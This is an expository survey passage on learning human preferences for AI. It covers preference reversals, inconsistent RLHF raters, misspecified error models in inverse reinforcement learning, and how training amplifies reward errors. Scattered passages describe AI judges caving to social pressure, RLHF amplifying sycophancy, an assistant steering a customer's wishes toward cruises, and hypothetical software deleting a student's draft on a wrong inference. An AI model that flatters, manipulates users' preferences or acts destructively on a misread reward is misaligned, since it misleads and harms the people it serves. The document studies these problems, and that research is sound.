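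A platform could test the last cause in the table cheaply. It would ask users which topics they want more of, after telling a random half, truthfully, that their answers will change their feeds for a month and telling the other half that their answers are only for research. If the first half asked for more celebrity gossip and less foreign news than the second, ordinary surveys would be overstating people's appetite for serious content, and the platform should give those surveys less weight.

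## Whether people have settled preferences to learn

A platform that surveys its users assumes they already have preferences. Some psychologists think people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, clicks, ratings and considered answers may conflict even when nobody is impulsive or careless. The evidence for constructed preferences began with gambling experiments around 1970 and now includes studies of the raters who help train language models.

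### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a modest win, the other a smaller chance of a large win, and both paid about the same on average. The table shows one pair and the answers of a student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards.

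| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) |
| Lose | 100 points (1 chance in 36) | 150 points (25 chances in 36) |
| Average result | 386 points | 385 points |
| Times he chose it | 3 | 0 |
| His selling prices | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

The selling price is the smallest number of points he would accept for the bet. He took the safe bet whenever he had to choose, yet he always put a higher price on the long shot. An experimenter could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about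 this trap, and two insisted that their answers showed how they really felt.

In the largest experiment, 173 students judged imaginary bets, and 73% of them later priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that someone who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't lower it enough for the odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In another experiment, a bigger gap between the two prizes made people more likely to price the long shot higher but had no effect on which bet they chose.

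The students might simply have made mistakes. To test this, suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident when choosing or pricing. The students' answers fell into four groups:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

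If accidents are equally likely whichever bet a student prefers, then, however common they are,

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits. Random error around one fixed preference, which is how Bradley–Terry represents mistakes, cannot explain these answers.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals in 1979 with real payments and stricter controls. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, recount that Grether and Plott expected the effect to vanish or at least shrink, but it persisted, and later researchers have found it easy to replicate and hard to eliminate. Collins and James (2015) note that James Cox and Grether partly succeeded in 1996, when they had people price the bets repeatedly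 in a market.

Loomes and Pogrebna found another way to reduce reversals. They had people choose many times between a bet and various sure sums, and used these choices to work out what the bet was worth to each person. These values rarely conflicted with the person's choices between bets. When the same people named a value directly, reversals were as common as usual.

### From reversals to constructed preferences

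The argument that people construct preferences when someone asks can be set out in four steps:

1. People rank the same options differently when the form of the question changes.
2. The differences follow a pattern that random error around one fixed ranking cannot produce.
3. Nothing shows that one form of question uncovers the real ranking while the others distort it.
4. In these cases, therefore, there is no single ranking for a system to learn, and the question partly creates the answer.

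Few people who study decisions dispute that the form of a question affects the preferences people express. It is less certain whether random error could explain this, and the answer seems to depend on what is at stake. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when payments rewarded truthful answers, stable preferences plus error fitted the data as well as any model could. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* also defends this model, but accepts that it fails when the bets are hypothetical. That exception matters for AI training because a rater who compares two answers to a stranger's medical question is in much the same position as a student judging an imaginary bet, since neither bears the consequences of the choice.

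The claim that no form of question is privileged is harder to assess. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people's choices agreed with one another, which gives some reason to trust choices. But they found that direct valuations were regular too, so consistency alone doesn't favour choices. No outside standard settles which of the two bets is better either, because they pay the same on average. The claim is weaker when one option is better in every way, since it takes no special form of question to find out whether people would rather win 1,600 points than 400 at the same odds. It applies best to options that are good in different ways, such as a safe bet and a long shot, or a kind answer and a blunt one.

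This well-replicated finding threatens preference learning more than the findings that replicated poorly. Designers lose one explanation of why people depart from their preferences if willpower doesn't run out, but if people construct their preferences, there may be no settled preferences to depart from. More data would not help, because a betting site that learned from ten million choices and another that learned from ten million selling prices could both make accurate predictions and still rank the same two bets in opposite orders.

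### The inner rational agent

Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by working out what the person would have chosen without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how a doctor could do this for an unconscious patient who had earlier answered a survey about risky treatments, with some conflicting answers. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the loss aversion and distorted probabilities, and uses what remains to choose a treatment. The software that inferred Alice's taste in lunch from her walk works similarly, but removes present bias.

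Infante and colleagues object that this method treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use it assume that consistent preferences will appear once they correct for the shell's errors, but they have no psychological explanation of how the inner agent would form those preferences. Equating the agent with System 2, the deliberate mode of thinking, doesn't help, because nobody has shown that deliberation produces a complete and consistent ranking of options.

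They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. With perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control, Joe would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever catches his eye, and his choice would still depend on the display even after all his errors were removed.

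In one experiment on the endowment effect, the median value of a mug was $7.12 for students selling one they had been given and $3.12 for students choosing between a mug and money. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, as when a household picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. There, the price provides a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

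Defenders of purified, or "laundered", preferences reply that their view doesn't require an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that her sugar binges damage it, and regrets each one. Her aims and beliefs imply that she should prefer fruit to cake, regardless of what mental process caused the binges. This is a good reply for people whose other attitudes clearly favor one option.

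In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) agrees that purification doesn't require an inner agent, but argues that people's attitudes are often too vague for purification to work. In one of her examples, someone is choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one close to nature. He might pick the small flat after a bad journey to work and the large one after seeing pictures of woodland. Even if rationality requires him to settle on one preference, it doesn't determine which one. Until he makes up his mind, there may be no fact about which flat serves his interests better.

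A designer can accept this without giving up on preferences altogether. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only when a person chooses it over the other however the two are presented. A property app could follow this rule by hiding flats that a user turns down however it displays them, and showing the rest in no particular order.

### Inconsistent raters

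A reward model can learn what raters value only if their answers express values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using two public datasets in which people score text on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot, and in 20% of these cases the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different words.

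Those are extreme cases. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests with equivalent meanings, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Most judgements therefore stayed similar when the wording changed, although three pairs are too few to establish a general rate.

The remedy depends on why the scores differ. Someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. If someone has no opinion but answers anyway, there is no preference to learn, and if someone reacts to the wording, the model learns about wording. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had scored identical text differently, and attributed 25 to a lack of any opinion and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. They relied on their own reading of the content, reasoning that a greeting gives people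 no basis for a preference. But PRISM's participants could see several models' answers side by side, so the scores for a greeting may have differed because of context rather than a lack of opinion. People may have scored the same greeting high next to worse ones and low next to better ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This filter might keep strict people instead of careful ones, because someone who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

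Raters can each be consistent and still disagree. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Clearer instructions would help if they differ only over the word's meaning, but not if they want different things from an assistant.

Developers who mix ratings with comparisons may get reversals like those with the two bets. In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported that the preferences implied by ratings and by comparisons differed about 60% of the time. Ties could explain part of this, since two answers can get the same rating. But they also found cases where people gave a denser answer the higher rating and then chose the more accurate one in a comparison. A developer could apply Lichtenstein and Slovic's test by having the same people rate and compare the same answers. If most of the mismatches are in the same direction, the form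 of the question is affecting which qualities the model learns.

The order of the options can also affect which one people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Developers can stop position from favouring one model by showing answers in random order, although this adds noise to the data.

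### Raters who defend the wrong answer

Wu tested whether raters notice when an experimenter switches their choice. Fifty people repeatedly picked the better of two chatbot answers. Four times, Wu showed each person the answer they had just rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They failed to object to 91% of the switches. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

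Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is good evidence that a rater's explanation is a poor check on her choice, but weaker evidence that the choice was arbitrary, because she may have had a reason when she picked the answer and forgotten it a page later. Ordinary training software also records the original pick without swapping the label. A more worrying result for developers is that Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a well-known dataset only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

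Using language models as judges creates other problems. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, and nine almost always corrected the error. But when Wu used social pressure to get models to abandon a choice they had made, they typically gave in about 91% of the time.

Telling people they made a choice they didn't make can also change what they want later. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people carried manipulated preferences for faces into later choices, and false feedback about political attitudes shifted voting intentions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that help shape people's preferences. Suppose a travel assistant keeps suggesting cruises until a customer starts asking for them. Her requests and satisfaction would look the same if she had always wanted a cruise, so an assistant that aims only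 to satisfy her can't distinguish a wish she already had from one it created.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Even a rater with settled aims can answer a different question from the one the software assumes. This matters when she compares sequences of actions, such as two clips of a robot at work. Most methods assume that she prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

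regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total possible from where it ends)

Suppose a delivery van in a computer game earns 50 points for reaching a house ten steps away, and each step costs 1 point. One clip shows it driving three steps towards the house, and another shows it driving three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a model based on total reward predicts that raters will split evenly. From the start, the van can earn at most 40 points. After the first clip it can still earn 43, which gives a regret of 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. After the second it can earn only 37, which gives a regret of 6. For a gap of 6, the same logistic formula as before predicts that over 99% of raters will prefer the first clip.

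Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than total reward did. They also proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited data can identify a reward function equivalent to theirs, a guarantee the total-reward model lacks in several settings. But to judge by regret, a rater must know roughly what the best actions would be. This is easy when judging a van's route on a small map, but hard when judging an AI agent halfway through a week's programming. When a rater compares two chatbot answers and nothing follows them, the two models agree, because the best possible result is the same for both answers and cancels out.

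*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change raters' answers to fit a preference model. The researchers showed people the total reward or regret for each clip, trained them to follow a model based on one of those measures, or reworded the question. All three interventions had significant effects.

In a game, this is a sensible way to get better data. The researchers have already fixed the points, so training only helps people express them in a form the software can interpret. But there are no such points for whether an answer about a divorce is kind enough. If developers trained raters to apply a formula to answers like that, the data would be more consistent, but the preferences would partly be the developers' own.

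### Standards for a role

Developers could also stop treating preferences as the final target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the idea that a system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences, or many people's combined preferences, as far as possible. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that the people with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

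The standards for an assistant that advises tenants, for example, might require it to state the law correctly, say when it is unsure, and keep conversations private. If a tenant gives a thumbs-up to a flattering but false account of her rights, the answer still fails those standards. The developers don't have to decide whether her thumbs-up reflects a real preference, a passing mood or the wording of the rating screen.

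This approach replaces some psychological assumptions with others. The people who negotiate a standard also answer questions, and the way a chair words a proposal could affect what they accept. Judges then have to decide whether the assistant's answers meet the standard, and they may disagree about what "respectful" means as much as raters disagree about what "helpful" means.

But the new assumptions are easier to satisfy. A panel makes far fewer decisions than a team of raters, and it has time to compare several wordings and hear objections, and can revise the result a year later. Its members also don't need to have held the standard before they met. Few people have a deep preference for driving on the left or the right, but people can still agree on a rule and have good reason to follow it.

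Role standards leave many choices open. They can require an assistant to describe two flats honestly to a tenant, but they don't specify which one she would rather live in. The assistant still has to ask her, and she may not have decided.

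## Inferring preferences when the error model is wrong

Even if the tenant knows which flat she wants, software that learns from her behaviour needs an error model. Designers are unlikely to get that model exactly right, given the evidence on present bias, loss aversion and willpower. Some wrong error models only make the inferred preferences less precise, while others reverse them.

### Extra noise and an unmodelled bias

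The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 73% preference for answer A over answer B into a reward gap of 1 because it assumes a fixed amount of noise. If the raters are really twice as noisy, the true gap is 2. The software then underestimates how much they prefer A, but it still ranks A first, because raters with noisy judgment still choose the better option more often unless the noise is so great that they are purely guessing.

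A bias can do more damage. Suppose a shop's app offers a customer a treat worth 6 to her now or one worth 10 to her later, and when choosing, she halves the value of anything later. She compares 6 with 5, so with the usual noise she takes the smaller treat 73% of the time. Software that assumes noise but no bias infers that the smaller treat is worth 1 more to her, when it is worth 4 less. More data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

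Always correcting for the bias would not solve the problem, because an unbiased customer who values the two treats at 6 and 5 would make exactly the same choices.

| | Customer with the bias | Customer without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of the treat now and the treat later | 6 and 10 | 6 and 5 |
| How often she takes the treat now | 73% | 73% |
| Inference if the software assumes only noise | She prefers the treat now (wrong) | She prefers the treat now (right) |
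| Inference if the software assumes that later treats count for half | She prefers the treat later (right) | She prefers the treat later (wrong) |

The reassuring result about noise also depends on every comparison being equally noisy. Suppose raters rush when they compare A with B, which doubles their noise, but take their time when they compare C with B. If A is really 2 points better than B and C is 1.5 points better, software that assumes ordinary noise throughout will infer gaps of 1 and 1.5 and rank C above A.

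### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The two customers illustrate a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value of everything she might do, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only her behaviour and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

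Many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true pair and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same. A chess player who wins most of her games may want to win and play well, or she may want to lose and consistently choose moves that work against that goal. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour regardless.

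Scientists usually deal with such surpluses of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find three very short explanations of anything a person does:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
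- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at every moment, and fails perfectly.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The one in which the person always succeeds takes revealed preference to its limit. A realistic account would be longer because it would include details such as how much an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less for wine. The sign-reversed version of the realistic account is almost the same length as the original.

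The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so more data cannot help. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but they would have to know the right answer first. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that realistic accounts are longer than the three degenerate ones, and they call this claim a conjecture. The sign-reversal result doesn't depend on it.

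A milder ambiguity exists even when the software has the right planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines rewards only up to certain adjustments that leave the behaviour unchanged. Those adjustments don't change which actions are best in the situation where the software observed the person, whereas a system that acted on rewards with the sign reversed would seek out whatever the person least wanted. Without any assumption about the planner, even a cautious policy is unsafe, because whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible.

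The result leaves open how much a designer has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share some, because they often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. With a few such assumptions, experiments like booking a gym class a week ahead become useful again. If the shop's app delayed both treats by another month, the biased customer would compare 3 with 5 and usually choose the larger treat, while the other customer would still usually choose the smaller. But someone who enjoys a treat more when it is spontaneous could behave just like the biased customer, and she would be right to take it now. A designer has to decide which of her wishes count before telling the app how to respond to her.

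### How much error is tolerable

Most designers are willing to assume that people are roughly competent, which rules out perverse planners. In practice, they still need to know how accurate the rest of the error model has to be.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined how wrong the standard models can be before they lead to wrong inferences. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no misspecification. The noisy-choice model, which extends the Bradley–Terry idea to sequences of actions, is more robust, and identifies the best course of action as long as the person's most likely action in each situation really is the best one. For it to rank every course of action correctly, which matters when the best one is unavailable, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise. The customer with the bias violates even the weaker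 condition, because her most likely choice is the worse treat.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about what the person's actions lead to. A nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of courses of action, although Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022 that it would give one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all courses of action alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, the worst-case distance is at least about 0.5.

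A small error in an assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in value. In a hypothetical deal, a woman gains 900 units of value now and loses 1,000 next month. Her discount factor is 0.90 a month, so she is indifferent. Software that assumes a factor of 0.91 will infer from her indifference that the deal is neutral. But it also uses 0.91 to plan for her, and at that factor the deal leaves her 10 units worse off. If her other preferences involve only 1 or 2 units, this error outweighs them, and a deal ten times larger would make the error ten times larger.

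Few people have preferences in which large amounts cancel so neatly, and Skalse and Abate accept that designers might avoid the problem if they could rule out such cases. The theorem about discount rates also doesn't apply when actions don't affect what happens next, as when a rater compares two chatbot answers. The theorem matters more for an agent that learns by watching someone run a household or a business.

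Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about typical cases, though they also prove that the worst case is bad. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of recorded actions they can construct a person who is as close as they like to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, this person departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, which would be a strange coincidence in real life.

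Their main theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely as the reward for something rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average gap between the assumed and the real behaviour, so a more accurate error model gives a tighter guarantee. The guarantee can still be very loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula gives an upper bound of 500 on the gap in behaviour, which is larger than the gap between any two such models could be.

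The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In small grid mazes, simulated people headed for a goal or settled for a nearer, smaller reward, with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. Some underestimated the slipping and some were short-sighted, and small errors in modelling these biases led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained software to imitate them. Players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were near-perfect pilots would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the error model from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation of real players, the estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

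That is good evidence about problems with one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad, but what a person wants from an assistant has far more dimensions. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that their measure of error can mislead. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together as numbers but imply opposite preferences.

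### When training amplifies the error

Collecting more judgements doesn't remove an error that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the objection that a few distressed raters would make no difference among thousands of others. Suppose 10% of raters always favour the blunter answer and the rest split evenly. Then 55% of the judgements favour bluntness, whether there are 100 raters or 100,000. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses a similar problem in software that has to guess at hidden parts of the situation. Its bound on the error in the reward has one term for the limited number of comparisons and another for the wrong guesses, and extra comparisons alone reduce only the first.

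Training a model on the reward can then turn a modest error into a large one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mixture of what users would accept and an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour. Suppose users accept a careful answer 80% of the time and a confident one 70% of the time, and the reward is four parts acceptance to one part confidence. The careful answer then scores 0.64 and the confident one 0.76. If the model starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often, it satisfies users 75% of the time. Under the paper's formula, moderate training raises the share of confident answers to 77% and lowers satisfaction to 72%. Stronger training makes nearly every answer confident, and satisfaction falls to 70%.

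The fitted reward can even reverse the overall preference in the comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with two pairs of answers and circular preferences among the four. By the paper's measure, the comparisons favour one pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are higher on average for the other. The example is contrived, but it means a developer cannot assume that a poorly fitting formula will get even the general direction of preference right.

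### Mistakes that carry information

Systematic mistakes can also help reveal preferences, provided the error model describes them correctly. A person who never errs reveals only which of two options she prefers. If she errs less often when more is at stake, the frequency of her mistakes also reveals how strong the preference is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a related conclusion about people who are still learning. In general, an observer can infer only their preferred action in each situation, but can infer much more if their choices follow the noisy-choice formula as they learn.

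In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. Their software knew exactly how each simulated person chose, and there were 64 possible reward functions. After 30 steps, the software had learned more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every kind of irrationality except one modelled on loss aversion.

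In a driving simulation, drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the software had to work out which of four reward functions they had. The typical probability it gave to the right one, converted from the paper's scores, was 50% for drivers who planned 3 steps ahead, 44% for 5 steps, and 25%, no better than guessing, for 7 steps. The far-sighted drivers all merged into the gap between two cars, whatever their reward function. The short-sighted ones left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preferences.

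When the software treated systematic biases as noise, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. In one maze, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. Software that assumes only noise infers that the larger reward isn't worth much more to her. But an approximate error model was often good enough. When the software assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it did much better in many cases than when it assumed only noise.

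Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in these tests because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. A designer therefore can't count on starting with the right kind of bias, which produced much of the benefit.

### Modelling the mind or settling for noise

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) make the strongest call for designers to use more psychology. Designers face what they call an inversion problem when they want to know a mental state but have data only on behaviour. Kleinberg et al. compare such data with sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance, and in their view designers similarly need psychology to infer mental states from clicks.

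Kleinberg et al. give the example of a smart pantry that orders food according to what its owner eats, so it replaces her few small bags of Doritos with large ones. Another example is software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, yet Kleinberg et al. know of no medical software that corrects for fatigue, and the training data usually don't include how long the doctor had been working.

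Kleinberg et al. also discuss Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook, whose feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated preferences would have. Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on slower choices, did not show this pattern. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to automatic behaviour. A laboratory version supports this explanation, since time pressure increased the bias, although feeds and friend suggestions also differ in other ways. The explanation requires only that people choose differently when hurried. More contentiously, Kleinberg et al. define preferences in general as what people would choose "more deliberately and consciously", which they link to System 2, and so they treat the deliberate choice as the true preference.

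The opposing argument is that a specific but wrong error model can be worse than treating errors as random noise. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. Software that attributes all her mistakes to a weakness for immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again. Software that treats her lateness as noise would misjudge when she wanted to finish, but would have no reason to delete the draft.

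Both sides have a point, and a designer can often tell which applies by asking whether an experiment could show that the error model is wrong. Kleinberg et al. give an example from web search, where people click on results near the top of the page partly because they look there first. Suppose 80% of visitors look at the first result and 8% click on it, while 20% look at the fifth and 4% click on it. Among those who look, 10% click on the first and 20% on the fifth, so the fifth is probably the better result. A search company can check this correction by shuffling the order for some visitors. Assumptions about a graduate student's motives are harder to test by experiment. Kleinberg et al. concede that methods for building psychological models into machine learning, person by person, are "entirely lacking".

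### Learning the biases from data

A designer who distrusts every ready-made error model could try to learn one. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the data contained. They simulated 12 kinds of people in grid mazes, some rational and some biased, with and without noise, and recorded 8,000 demonstrations. They measured how much of the available reward a system could earn for each person by acting on the preferences it had inferred.

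| Error model | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| People choose with noise | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The version in that row inferred almost nothing useful about preferences, yet it was better at predicting behaviour. For perfectly rational people in mazes with new walls, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect choice. A team that judged its error model by predictive accuracy alone would have chosen the version that inferred little about preferences.

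Learning people's biases also introduces error, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. When the people were perfectly rational, an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choice earned 98% of the maximum, against about 87% for the learned models. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more mixed. Averaged over the six kinds of people without noise, the exact planner earned 96% and the model learned from known rewards earned 87%. For the six noisy kinds, the exact planner earned 48% and the learned model 92%. The exact planner did well with biased people partly because those people usually reached the best square in the end, so their behavior still revealed most of what they wanted.

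*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, again using tasks where someone knows or can label the rewards. This is feasible for a game with a score, but when someone chooses what to watch after work, the label would have to come from her own later judgement, which requires another error model. What the software learns must also carry over to new tasks, and Shah and colleagues expect people's biases to differ between tasks.

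### Keeping several explanations open

Software can average over several error models instead of relying on one, which protects the user against a confident mistake. Suppose the shop's app considers only the two explanations of its customer's choices. If she has the bias, the later treat is worth 4 more to her than the other one, and if not, it is worth 1 less. An app that maximises her expected benefit will recommend the later treat whenever it gives the bias a probability above 20%, even though she chooses the other one nearly three times out of four. Her ordinary choices can't correct that probability, since both explanations predict them equally well, so the recommendation depends on the designer's initial guess.

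A different kind of evidence can shift the guess. Say the app starts with a 50% probability of the bias and asks the customer which treat she would rather have had, and such answers are right 90% of the time. If she names the later treat, the probability of the bias rises to 90%. If she names the other one, it falls to 10%, and the app goes back to recommending the immediate treat. The weak point is the assumed 90% accuracy, which is itself an error model for surveys. Kleinberg et al. suggest surveying a small sample and applying the lessons to similar people and items. This requires fewer surveys than asking everyone, but, as platforms have found, the predicted answers can be poor.

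Richer questions also help when raters disagree. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But none of these raters puts B first, whereas a third would if the six rankings were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify such a mixture of preferences and that raters have to rank at least three answers. Ranking takes raters longer, and it does not correct a bias they all share.

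When several explanations fit the evidence, software can choose a reward function that does well under all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives an extreme case. Suppose the evidence shows only that one plan is at least as good as any other. A reward function that makes all plans equally good fits this evidence, but acting on it could lead the software to a worthless plan. A reward function that makes the known plan the only best one fits equally well and avoids this risk. Choosing this way has no downside when some plan is good under every explanation. No such plan exists for the shop's customer, because each treat is wrong under one of the two possible explanations.

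The remaining option is to let people correct the system. Skalse and Abate advise developers to examine a learned reward function before relying on it, and to consider training methods that allow for errors in it. Checks like these slow a system down, and every question or confirmation takes some of the user's attention. Corrections are also behaviour, so the system has to interpret them too. If the pantry's owner orders a large bag of Doritos at midnight and cancels it at breakfast, the pantry has two conflicting corrections. It could ask her on a calm afternoon to choose a weekly limit and decide how much notice she must give to change it.
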